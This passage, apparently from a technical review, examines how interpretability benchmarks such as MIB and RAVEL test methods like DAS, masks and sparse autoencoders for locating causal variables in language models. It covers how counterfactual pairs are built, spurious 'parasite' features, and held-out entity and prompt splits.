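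Masking also varies. MIB's mask has no λ penalty, so it can copy any number of coordinates if doing so lowers the loss. MIB expands the abbreviation DBM as "desiderata-based masking" in the main text and "differential binary masking" in the appendix.

### How large a feature may be

A larger feature usually changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs other attributes more. Huang and colleagues tuned the feature size. For RLAP, DAS and MDAS, they tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions and kept the size that scored best on development data, separately for each attribute. For the other methods, they varied the L1 penalty, which changes the size indirectly.

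The best feature size differed by method, so using a single size for all of them would have put some methods at a disadvantage. DAS and MDAS usually did best with large features, such as 512 or 2,048 directions, though MDAS still scored well with about 4% of the dimensions. RLAP usually needed only 32 or 128 directions for attributes that a linear classifier could predict well.

MIB fixes the number of directions for DAS according to the variable:

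| Variable | Directions in the DAS feature |
|---|---|
| Answer position, carry | 16 |
| Repeated name and its position (IOI) | 32 |
| Country, continent, language | One eighth of the residual stream |
| Answer token | Half of the residual stream |

The one-eighth figure comes from Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used 512 of 4,096 dimensions. The answer token gets half because token vectors occupy many dimensions. Sixteen directions should be more than enough for the answer position if the model stores it linearly, because its four values span at most three dimensions. By the same reasoning, the carry, which has two values, would need only one direction.

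Fixing the sizes saves computation and removes one way of tuning a method to the benchmark, but it restricts only DAS, because the masks' sizes are learned during fitting. A fixed size may also suit one language model but not another.

Mueller and colleagues say that they did not search exhaustively for good settings for any baseline. The learning rate was 0.01 for every task except IOI, where it was 1.0. On ARC (Easy), training made two passes through about 9,000 pairs for Gemma-2 and one for Llama-3.1. On the color questions, it made eight passes through about 300 pairs. The results therefore reflect reasonable default settings, and tuning could easily erase differences of one or two points.

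### Results for the answer position

The answer position is a good variable for comparing the baselines because it appears in two tasks with the same causal model but very different amounts of data. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets.

| Method | ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 | Colors, Gemma-2 | Colors, Llama-3.1 | Colors, Qwen-2.5 |
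|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
| Mask on PCA | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) |
| Mask on SAE | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | not tested |
| Full vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |

DAS has the highest mean in every column, but its lead over the runner-up ranges from 18 points on Qwen-2.5 to 2 points on ARC with Llama-3.1. *MIB* treats DAS as a skyline, a high mark for judging featurizers that learn without supervision, because DAS is the only baseline that learns its coordinates from the causal model. The SAE doesn't have that information, so DAS's lead over it shows the value of training coordinates for the variable in question.

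The three masks can be compared more fairly because they differ only in their coordinates. SAE features score 8 to 14 points below neurons on average. In all four columns with an SAE result, the SAE mask at its best layer also scores below copying the whole activation at its best layer. A neuron mask can copy the whole activation by selecting every neuron, but an SAE mask that selects every feature still leaves the base input's reconstruction error in place. The low scores may therefore come partly from information that the SAE never captured, as well as from features that mix the answer position with something else.

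PCA does about as well as neurons on ARC, or slightly better, but on the color questions it falls 11 points behind with Gemma-2 and 13 with Llama-3.1. Neurons and DAS score about the same on both tasks. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA falls behind because around 100 examples are too few to compute good components. A hundred activations can span at most a hundred directions, a small fraction of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B. The public SAEs avoid this problem because they were trained elsewhere, and they score similarly on the two tasks.

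PCA also did better on ARC than in RAVEL, where it scored slightly below full copying. The change from a classifier to a trained mask plausibly explains part of the difference, but the tasks and models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### RAVEL as a test for sparse autoencoders

Choosing SAE features with an intervention-trained mask predates MIB. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used this method to test whether public SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. To make the test as easy as possible, they began each prompt with five solved examples and kept only the 40 cities that fit in a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 Small knew. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 interventions for each attribute, which they split randomly into 70% for training,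 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

The four SAEs tested were one from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. The Apollo SAEs were also trained to preserve the language model's output after reconstruction. Each score is the average of the accuracy on the attribute that should change and the accuracy on the one that should not.

| Features | Layer 1, swapping country | Layer 1, swapping continent | Layer 5, swapping country | Layer 5, swapping continent |
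|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 40 and 39 |

The OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the others did worse. DAS shows that linear features for the two attributes exist, so the SAEs' failure is not due to a limit of the model. Part of the failure came from inaccurate reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the SAE's reconstruction and made no swap, GPT-2 Small still gave the right country in 95% of cases with the OpenAI SAE but in only 56% with Bloom's.

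The neuron baseline is weak. At layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons to swap the country and 12% to swap the continent. In both cases the model was nearly always right about the country but right about the continent less than half of the time. Copying all the neurons for the country and none for the continent would give a similar pattern if a little under half of the city pairs shared a continent. A score of about 72 may therefore reflect almost no separation of the two attributes, which makes the SAEs' failure to exceed it more serious.

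DAS, which here learned its directions and a mask together, also used large features. At layer 1, it swapped 76% of the dimensions to intervene on the country and 21% to intervene on the continent. Its features would have been much smaller under MIB's limit of one eighth.

Karvonen and colleagues turned RAVEL into one of SAEBench's eight metrics. They used three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), keeping the 500 entities and 90 templates that the language model handled best. They chose the features with an MDBM mask, which they trained on 7,000 examples, half of which should change the answer and half should not, and tested on another 3,000. As a skyline, they trained MDAS and the mask together, which scored 0.87. This combination had more parameters, so they trained it for ten passes through the data instead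 of two.

SAEBench reports on over 200 SAEs of seven types, trained mainly on Gemma-2-2B. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL. They learn a nested series of dictionaries, from a few broad features to many specific ones, which may help to keep "continent" apart from "country". The standard ReLU design, which Huang and colleagues used for RAVEL's original SAE baseline, did worst, so results from that baseline may not represent SAEs in general.

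RAVEL scores also rose with the number of features active at once and were best with more than 400, whereas researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into one feature. Better reconstruction could also contribute, since reconstruction improves with more active features and SAEBench leaves out the error term. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than some of the SAE types they beat.

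To check how much these scores depend on chance, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the RAVEL metric with five random seeds on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The combined score averaged 0.706, well short of the 0.87 skyline, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The Cause score averaged 0.676 and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Since the combined score is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by almost as much as Cause rose between seeds. The seed seems to affect how the mask trades Cause against Iso, with little effect on overall performance.

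For two SAEs with one run each, Chanin calculates that the smallest reliable difference is about 0.004 in the combined score and about 0.075 in Cause. These thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation, and training an SAE adds more. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The combined RAVEL score was one of only seven metrics out of 34 that distinguished differences between the variants from chance. A different variant had the best Cause score for each of the three training seeds.

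A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other metrics against artificial data with known features, but could not check RAVEL this way because it requires intervening on a real language model. Chanin also cites 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including one of causal editing. Running RAVEL's mask on random features would show how much of an SAE's score comes from the mask.

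## How pairs of inputs are built to tell one variable from another

The answer-position scores are averages over three kinds of prompt pair, and a feature can pass every pair of one kind but fail many of another. So whether a method seems to have found a variable depends partly on which pairs a suite includes.

A pair is informative about a feature only if rival hypotheses about what the feature holds predict different outputs. The hypothesis that it holds the intended variable usually has at least three rivals. The feature may hold nothing the model uses, in which case the output stays at the base input's answer. It may hold everything, in which case the output becomes the counterfactual input's answer. Or it may hold a related variable, such as the letter of the correct option instead of its position. In the best pairs, the intended hypothesis predicts an output that none of these rivals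 predicts. The earlier example of 13 + 25 and 27 + 46 distinguishes it from the first two rivals.

### The position of an answer or its letter

One of the color questions in *MIB* states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its color, and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The answer is D, the fourth option. Mueller and colleagues built several counterfactual inputs from this question, and the table shows what each hypothesis predicts for them.

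| Change in the counterfactual input | Its own answer | Output if the feature holds the position | Output if it holds the answer token | Output if it holds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C | D |
| The letters become E, Z, F and L | L | D | L | D |
| Both changes | F | C | F | D |
| Salmon meat becomes a banana | D | D | D | D |

Only the pair that changes both the position and the letters gives three different predictions. Copying the position makes the model choose the third option of the salmon question, C, while copying the answer token makes it output F. If only the position changes, copying either variable gives C, so the pair can't distinguish them. If only the letters change, copying a position feature should have no effect. This pair can reveal that a feature also carries the letter, but it can't distinguish a position feature from one that does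 nothing at all.

MIB's score for the answer position averages over the first three rows. A swap that never changes the output passes on the second kind of pair and fails on the other two, so it should score 33%. Muratore and Mathis measured 33% both for a random subspace and for making no edit. The full-vector baseline averages 44% on the color questions with Gemma-2, so it scores only 11 points more than making no edit.

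They also scored each kind of pair separately, using Gemma-2's layer 17 at the last token of the prompt. They retrained DAS for as many steps as their own method and averaged both methods' scores over three random seeds.

| What differs between the two prompts | Usable test pairs | DAS | Muratore and Mathis's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Letters only | 35 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
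| Both | 37 | 85.6 | 79.3 |

Pairs that change only the position don't distinguish the methods. The methods differ most on pairs that change both, where DAS leads by about six points. There are only 37 such pairs, so this lead amounts to two or three pairs.

A wrong output can also show what else a feature contains. Muratore and Mathis examined the 44 pairs with both changes where the two hypotheses predict different letters. In the other six, the random letters happened to agree. Swapping the DAS feature produced the letter predicted by the position in 77% of cases, the counterfactual's own letter in 5%, and some other output in the rest. With no edit, the output matches the counterfactual's letter by coincidence in 7% of cases, so there is no sign that the DAS feature carries the letter. Copying the whole activation produced the letter predicted by the position in 46% of cases and the counterfactual's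 own letter in 14%.

The most informative pairs are also the scarcest, because the models make more mistakes with unusual letters. Gemma-2's accuracy on the test questions falls from 100% with the letters A to D to 70% with random letters, and Qwen-2.5's falls from 100% to 52%. MIB scores only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, so the table above omits 15 of the 50 letter-only pairs and 13 of the 50 pairs with both changes.

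For the answer token, even the best pairs can't rule out a feature that contains the whole activation. The token is the model's output, so copying it should always produce the counterfactual input's answer. Copying the whole activation at the last token in the last layer must also produce that answer, as *MIB* points out. Accordingly, the full-vector baseline scores 99% or 100% at its best layer with every model on both multiple-choice tasks. Averaged over layers, it scores 35% to 77%, while DAS scores 86% to 95%. For this variable, a high score is informative only in layers where the model has not yet computed its output.

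### New labels for the same positions

Muratore and Mathis also tested whether the features carry position or letter by freezing the features they had trained on the original questions and relabeling the options in either prompt. If the counterfactual question is labeled 1 to 4 and the base question has letters, a feature that carries the label would push the model towards a digit, and one that carries the position would push it towards a letter. With the learned features, including the one from DAS, the model gave the letter at the right position in 92% to 96% of pairs.

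Swaps were less successful in the reverse case, where the base question had digits. Only 45% to 49% of them moved the answer to the right position, although Gemma-2 answers 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly without intervention. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the feature encodes the position independently of the counterfactual's labels, but that the model doesn't rely on this feature alone when it answers with a digit. The lower success rate would not appear in a suite whose base questions all use letters.

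Relabeling can also make a test easier without the researcher noticing. When both prompts used the labels a to d, every learned feature scored 100%, but so did copying the whole activation. If the four letters always appear in the same order, the letter determines the position, so the pair no longer distinguishes the letter variable from the position variable.

### Pairs in which nothing relevant changes

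Changing one variable in a prompt also changes the prompt's wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter in experiments that edit only the prompt, not the model's activations. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the answer of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the result of the gender swap alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. The researchers recommend comparing every targeted edit with edits that preserve the meaning.

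An interchange intervention is less exposed to this problem because it copies one feature and leaves the base prompt's text unchanged. However, that feature may also carry information about other differences between the prompts. The banana question in the last row of the first table would be a natural control. It has the same position and letter as the salmon question, so copying either variable from it should leave the answer at D, and any change would come from something else in the feature. Mueller and colleagues supply such pairs for the color questions but leave them out of the causal-variable scores. They made none for the science questions in ARC, whose wording varies too much for a simple substitution.

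### The carry that was probably an output digit

For two-digit addition, *MIB* gives 11 + 71 as an example of a counterfactual input for the base input 17 + 75. The main text describes such pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but 7 + 5 produces a carry and 1 + 1 does not. The appendix instead describes these counterfactuals as adding a carry where the base has none and removing it where the base has one, which fits the arithmetic.

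The correct sums are 92 and 82. Removing the carry from the base calculation should give 82, which is also the counterfactual's answer. A feature that only copies the answer's tens digit, or the whole answer, therefore passes too.

This happens with every pair built in the same way. Let the tens digits of the base be a and b, and let its ones digits be x and y, with x + y at least 10. The counterfactual keeps a and b and has ones digits that add up to x + y − 10. The sums are then

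base: 10(a + b + 1) + (x + y − 10)

counterfactual: 10(a + b) + (x + y − 10)

Setting the carry to 0 in the base calculation removes the 1 from its first bracket, leaving the counterfactual's sum. Mueller and colleagues held as much of the input and output constant as possible so that a swap would have fewer unintended effects. But because only the carry and the tens digit of the sum change, the two always change together.

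A pair of unrelated sums avoids this. In another MIB example, the base is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47.

| What the feature holds | 17 + 75 with 11 + 71 | 17 + 25 with 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 92 | 42 |
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |

When Mueller and colleagues ran DAS on Llama-3.1 with the pairs that differ in the carry, it seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but with randomly chosen sums it failed completely. They conclude that the feature it had found probably represents the tens digit of the output.

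MIB's published score gives the two kinds of pair equal weight, so it doesn't show this contrast. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Muratore and Mathis note that the addition scores differ between versions of MIB. The addition scores here are from the latest version they found, which they could reproduce from the released code. They added the random subspace as a floor.

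| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on PCA | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

Two random sums agree on whether there is a carry about half of the time, and in those cases the swap should leave the output unchanged. A swap that does nothing is therefore right on about half of the random pairs and none of the pairs that differ in the carry, or about 25% overall. A feature that copies the entire answer is right on all of the pairs that differ in the carry and almost none of the random ones, or about 50% overall. DAS's best layer in Llama-3.1 scores 65%, which is higher than both. But that 65% could be an average of 80% on the pairs that differ in the carry and 50% on the random pairs, which is no better on the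 random pairs than a swap that does nothing. Separate scores for the two kinds of pair would be much more useful than the average.

In Gemma-2, no method scores far above the floor, and masks on neurons, principal components and SAE features all do slightly better than DAS. Mueller and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the gap between the models. Llama-3.1 reads and writes a number such as 82 as one token, whereas Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit. Muratore and Mathis found a sign that tokenization also affects the scoring. At one layer, their own method reached 46% when the model wrote its answer freely, but 71% when they instead checked whether the model preferred the sum with the carry or the one without it. The swap often shifted the preference correctly, but the digits the model then wrote formed some other number.

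Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that better methods might find. Arad and colleagues report that one entry in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition added a non-linear function to DAS during training. It scored 53% on the carry in Llama-3.1, with 65% at its best layer, compared with 54% and 65% for DAS without the addition. This is weak evidence against the non-linear explanation, since the entry tested only one simple kind of non-linearity.

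A failed search for a variable also doesn't settle whether the model represents it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), interventions on a learned carry subspace did not support a simple account of how the model carries. According to the paper's appendix, such a null result does not show that the carry is missing from the network.

### Passing fair pairs without finding the carry

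Testing on random sums rules out the output digit, but a feature can pass this test and still play no part in the model's ordinary addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Llama-3.1 in *Parasite Features*. In their example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the counterfactual is 18 + 11 = 29. Copying the carry from the counterfactual into the base should give 81, the answer to neither prompt.

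A one-dimensional version of DAS did poorly. A slightly more flexible featurizer produced the predicted sums much more reliably, most of all in layer 20. It rotates the activation, applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of them.

To test whether the model needs the two directions the featurizer found, Sutter and colleagues removed both from the activation. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. If the model used the featurizer's directions to carry, removing them should have made about half of the sums wrong. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need these directions.

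They attribute this to the featurizer joining two unrelated directions. One separates sums with and without a carry, and the other moves the model's answer up or down by ten. They call the result a parasite feature and illustrate it with a language model in which one number encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on later computation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model doesn't use it. The second makes the next verb singular if negative and plural if positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), since both call for "is". Now replace the first activation's part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second activation's. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the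 first activation gives (0, 0), which is on the border between "is" and "are". The swap has made gender affect the verb, although the model itself never uses gender that way.

The diagonal is the best that a single rotated direction can do in this example. At any other angle, the second number moves by less than 1. A general linear map has no such limit, because the direction it reads and the direction it writes can differ:

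h′ = h(b) + v (w · (h(c) − h(b))), with w · v = 1

With w = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3), the swap uses only the gender and gives (1, 5), which is clearly plural. A small increase in flexibility can therefore matter a lot. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

They trained both kinds of featurizer on this nonsensical rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and again found a strong effect with the more flexible one. They could also use the direction that detects a carry to shift sums by amounts other than ten, which no one would expect a carry to do. These deliberately false variables serve the same purpose as the arbitrary next words in CausalGym. If a method can "find" them on a set of pairs, its success on those pairs is not enough evidence that a variable is real, because a real feature and a spurious one predict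 the same output for every pair.

### Questions and Wikipedia sentences about cities

City attributes pose a similar problem to addition. Suppose the base input asks for the country of Paris, and the counterfactual input asks for the country of Tokyo. Copying the country from the counterfactual run should change the answer to "Japan", but so would copying the answer the model is about to give. If the counterfactual asks for Tokyo's language instead, copying the country should still produce "Japan", while copying the answer should produce "Japanese".

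Half of the counterfactuals for the city task in *MIB* are questions about a different attribute from the one in the base input. The other half are statements from Wikipedia that mention a city. Muratore and Mathis give the example "Spartak Trnava won 3–1 on aggregate", in which the Slovak city of Trnava appears only as part of a football club's name.

Localizing variables was harder with Wikipedia sentences as counterfactuals than with attribute questions. Mueller and colleagues show this for the country variable in Gemma-2. DAS reached high accuracy in layers 18 and 19 with attribute questions. Its scores with Wikipedia sentences followed a similar pattern but were generally lower, with a meaningful signal at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers. Copying the whole activation scored at or below about 50% at both token positions.

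Part of the reason for using sentences without a question, according to Mueller and colleagues, is that they produce fewer false positives. A question makes the model prepare an answer, which can match the expected output by coincidence. A question probably also makes the attribute easier to find for a legitimate reason, because a model asked for Tokyo's language will tend to retrieve facts about Tokyo and bring them to the end of the prompt. When a football match report mentions Trnava, the model has little need to recall which country the city is in, and the final token has more to do with football than with geography. The feature then has to come from the city's name itself. Success on these sentences is therefore better evidence that a method found a stored attribute rather than a step in answering a question.

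Two cities can also share an attribute, in which case swapping it tests nothing. Results from random subspaces indicate how often this happens in MIB. Half of the base prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should leave alone, so a swap with no effect scores 50%, plus whatever it gains from pairs in which both cities have the same value for the swapped attribute. Muratore and Mathis's random subspaces average 50% or 51% for country, 55% or 56% for language, and 61% or 62% for continent. If these subspaces have almost no effect, then the two cities share a continent in nearly a quarter of the pairs that should test it. Random pairing therefore produces more pairs that test nothing when a variable has few values.

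### Why every method gets the same pairs

MIB fixes the counterfactual inputs for each prompt in the training, validation and test data because, Mueller and colleagues argue, the counterfactual largely defines the task. Their example is indirect object identification, where the researcher may replace a name with a random one or swap the two names. A random replacement tests how the model prefers the right name to an unfamiliar one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

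The results above show how scores could differ if each research group chose its own pairs. A group that changed only the answer position could report 100% for the answer-position feature in Gemma-2, while a group that also changed the letters would report 80% or 85% for the same feature. For the carry, a feature could appear to succeed with one choice of pairs and fail with another. Neither group would have to be dishonest, since pairs that differ as little as possible are a sensible default in most experiments.

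Testing every method on the same pairs makes scores comparable, but the pairs may still fail to tell one variable from another. If all methods had been tested only on sums that differ in the carry, any of them could have located an output digit instead of the carry, and the one that copied the digit best would have ranked highest. MIB's random pairs revealed this problem because they were a second, independent design. Methods can also be trained on pairs outside the fixed test set, which raises the question of whether a hand-built list is useful for training at all.

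### What hand-built pairs are worth in training

A list like MIB's supplies a partner for each base prompt and the answer that the swap should produce. Muratore and Mathis varied these separately in a November 2026 experiment on the color questions. They searched for the answer position in Gemma-2 using a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 17 and the last token.

The pairing was either MIB's own or a random one in which no prompt was its own partner. The training target was either the answer predicted by the causal model or the model's own probabilities. The second target came from running the unmodified model on the counterfactual prompt and recording how it divided its probability among the four positions. The subspace was then trained so that, after the swap, the model divided its probability the same way among the base prompt's options. For example, if the model put 82% on the second option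 of the counterfactual question and 6% on each of the others, the swap should reproduce those percentages.

To keep the comparison fair, they gave all versions the same optimizer and amount of training. They also limited the random pairings to the 108 prompts that serve as base inputs in MIB's list. They then added two versions. One kept the list's base and counterfactual prompts but shuffled the pairings, and the other drew random pairs from all 383 training prompts that the model answers correctly.

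| Pairs used in training | Target: the model's own probabilities | Target: the causal model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIB's pairs | 89.94 | 91.40 |
| The same prompts with shuffled partners | 89.87 | 90.06 |
| The 108 base prompts, paired at random | 84.24 | lower than 84.24 |
| All 383 prompts, paired at random | 90.84 | not tested |

Shuffling the partners lowered the score by 0.07 points with the model's probabilities as the target and by 1.34 with the causal model's answer. Both losses are small, since a single test pair accounts for about 0.8 points. Replacing the list's counterfactual prompts with its base prompts lowered the score by a further 5.63 points. Drawing on all 383 prompts recovered the whole loss and brought the score within 0.6 points of the fully supervised version, a gap smaller than the variation between random seeds. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the list is useful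 mainly because it supplies a varied pool of counterfactual inputs.

The rule for good pairs suggests why the pool matters. The base prompts in MIB's examples all have the letters A to D in order. If the same is true of the 108 in this experiment, pairing them with one another changes the position but never the set of letters. Copying the position and copying the letter then predict the same output for every pair, so training cannot distinguish between them. The counterfactual prompts include random letters, so a random partner from that pool will usually separate the two hypotheses. On this reading, design effort still matters, but it goes into writing varied prompts rather than choosing how to pair them. However, Muratore and Mathis tested only one variable at one site, and the conclusion may not carry over to tasks in which most random pairs are uninformative.

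They also compared their method with DAS, giving each 768 training updates. DAS trained on MIB's pairs and scored 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. Their method trained on random pairs and scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how the training loss treated probability outside the listed answers. Since the two are about equal here, some of their method's higher scores against MIB's published baselines, such as 80% versus 74% for the answer position on ARC with Llama-3.1, probably reflect more data and training.

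The choice of target matters more when the model gives wrong answers, as in Muratore and Mathis's experiment with science questions. Gemma-2 got the counterfactual question wrong in 111 test pairs. The subspace trained on the model's probabilities reproduced the position of that wrong answer in 86% of these pairs, compared with 72% for the subspace trained on correct answers. On MIB's test, which expects correct answers, the subspace trained on correct answers scored 71.5% and the one trained on the model's probabilities scored 70.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds.

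Their method does worse on RAVEL's city attributes, where it scores below DAS for every attribute in both models. The table again gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Attribute and model | DAS | Muratore and Mathis's method |
|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 68 (80) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 54 (60) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 59 (64) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 64 (77) |
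| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 54 (63) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 60 (67) |

A Wikipedia sentence, such as one about a football match, doesn't prompt the model for a city's attribute, so the output contains no attribute probabilities to copy. Muratore and Mathis had to get the target from a separate prompt about the city. The answers were often spread over many countries, continents and languages, and the correct continent ranked first in only 44% of cases. The model nearly always picks one of the four labels in a multiple-choice question, but its probabilities on an open question about a city are much less reliable evidence of what it stores. For these open questions, the causal model's definite answer gives DAS a better training signal.

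## Held-out entities, held-out prompts and filtering by model accuracy

A method that learns from examples can score well by memorizing them. DAS with 512 directions has about two million trainable parameters, easily enough to memorize details of the cities and sentences in its training data. To detect this, a suite has to test the method on examples it wasn't trained on, and RAVEL offers two ways to do that.

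In the Entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assign half the entities of each type to training, a quarter to development and a quarter to testing, and use the same prompt templates for all three. In the Context split, they divide the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keep the entities the same.

Suppose a method is trained on Paris, Tokyo and Lima to find the feature that encodes a city's country. An Entity test might swap Oslo's country into a prompt about Cairo, using wording that appeared in training. A method that has only learned to recognize the training cities will fail. A Context test might swap Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris that is written as a new sentence or a data record. This test detects features that produce the right answer only with familiar wording.

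### Why probes pass one test and fail the other

The linear probes at layer 7 of Llama2-7B show how different the two tests are. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on development data for selected attributes.

| Attribute | New prompts | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| City: country | 100 | 78 |
| City: timezone | 100 | 68 |
| City: latitude | 100 | 18 |
| Laureate: field | 100 | 82 |
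| Laureate: award year | 100 | 8 |
| Verb: past tense | 100 | 0 |
| Object: color | 100 | 49 |
| Occupation: gender bias | 99 | 17 |

On new prompts, the probes are nearly perfect for all 23 attributes, including those they cannot predict at all for new entities. This can happen because the filtered data contain at most 800 entities of any one type, while each activation has 4,096 numbers. If the activations h₁, …, hₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any target values y₁, …, yₙ there is a vector w with w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every i. A linear probe can therefore fit any label for each entity, even a random one, and predict it on new prompts just by identifying the entity.

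Recognizing it is easy because the model processes text from left to right. The activation at "Paris" depends only on the text up to that word, so "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a city in the continent of" produce the same activation there. The probe's input changes only when a template puts other text before the name, such as a worked example about Toronto. The 100% for past tense is therefore not evidence that the model has a past-tense direction.

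The Context split is a more demanding test for interventions, because the rest of the model has to use the swapped feature while processing new wording. But a method trained on every test entity may still succeed with a feature that works only for those entities.

A probe can also fail on new entities where an intervention succeeds. For the gender bias of occupations, DAS changed the answer as intended in 76% of swaps between new occupations, but the probe was right for only 17%. Much of the difference is probably due to labels that are near-equivalents, such as "he", "his" and "male". The probe has to choose among these from the activation alone, whereas in an intervention the prompt determines the form.

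### RAVEL's results on both splits

RAVEL's main results are Disentangle scores, which are the mean of the Cause and Iso scores, averaged over the five entity types. Huang and colleagues tuned each method on development data and reported a single run on the test data.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 |
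| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS leads on both splits, followed by DAS and MDBM. DBM beats the adversarial probe RLAP by 3.4 points on new entities but trails it by 1.1 on new prompts. The reversal comes from laureates and occupations, where RLAP leads on new prompts by 4.1 and 7.4 points respectively. DBM stays ahead for cities, verbs and physical objects. Without occupations, DBM leads on new prompts too, 51.8 to 51.3. The filtered data have 30 templates for the four occupation attributes, so the test uses about two templates per attribute. A different random choice of templates might well have reversed the order again.

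MDAS gains more than any other method from the switch to new prompts. Its scores by entity type show where the gain comes from.

| Entity type | Cause, new entities | Cause, new prompts | Iso, new entities | Iso, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 57.1 | 55.4 | 89.8 | 85.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 34.0 | 51.5 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Verb | 8.8 | 26.8 | 90.2 | 80.8 |
| Physical object | 33.9 | 61.4 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
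| Occupation | 28.5 | 45.8 | 83.4 | 75.9 |

For every entity type except cities, MDAS changes far more answers when it is tested on entities it trained on. For a laureate's country of birth, its Cause score is 73% for laureates seen in training and 28% for new ones. A feature that represented country of birth in general should also work for new people, so much of what MDAS learned here is probably specific to individual laureates. City features transfer much better, with a Cause score for country of 66% for new cities and 71% for familiar cities in new prompts.

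Methods can also fail when the prompt wording is new. When MDAS swaps a city's language, it changes the answer correctly in 52% of cases for new cities but in only 20% for new prompts. The other four supervised methods also do worse on new prompts for this attribute, by 5 to 20 points. Each city attribute has only about four test templates, so one or two awkward ones could explain the drop.

MDAS ranks first on average, but DAS scores 0.1 to 2.3 points higher for verbs on both splits and for physical objects on new entities. The Entity score is more relevant than the score on new prompts to a claim that a model has a general variable for country or birth year. MDAS's average lead over DAS is 3.6 points on the Entity score, compared with 8.3 on new prompts.

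Some studies that use RAVEL's data hold out neither entities nor prompts. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs of cities at random, so nearly all of the 40 cities must have appeared in both training and testing. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, far more than 40, so a linear method could in principle tell all the cities apart. DAS's high scores in these tests therefore don't show that its subspaces would work for other cities.

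### What MIB holds out

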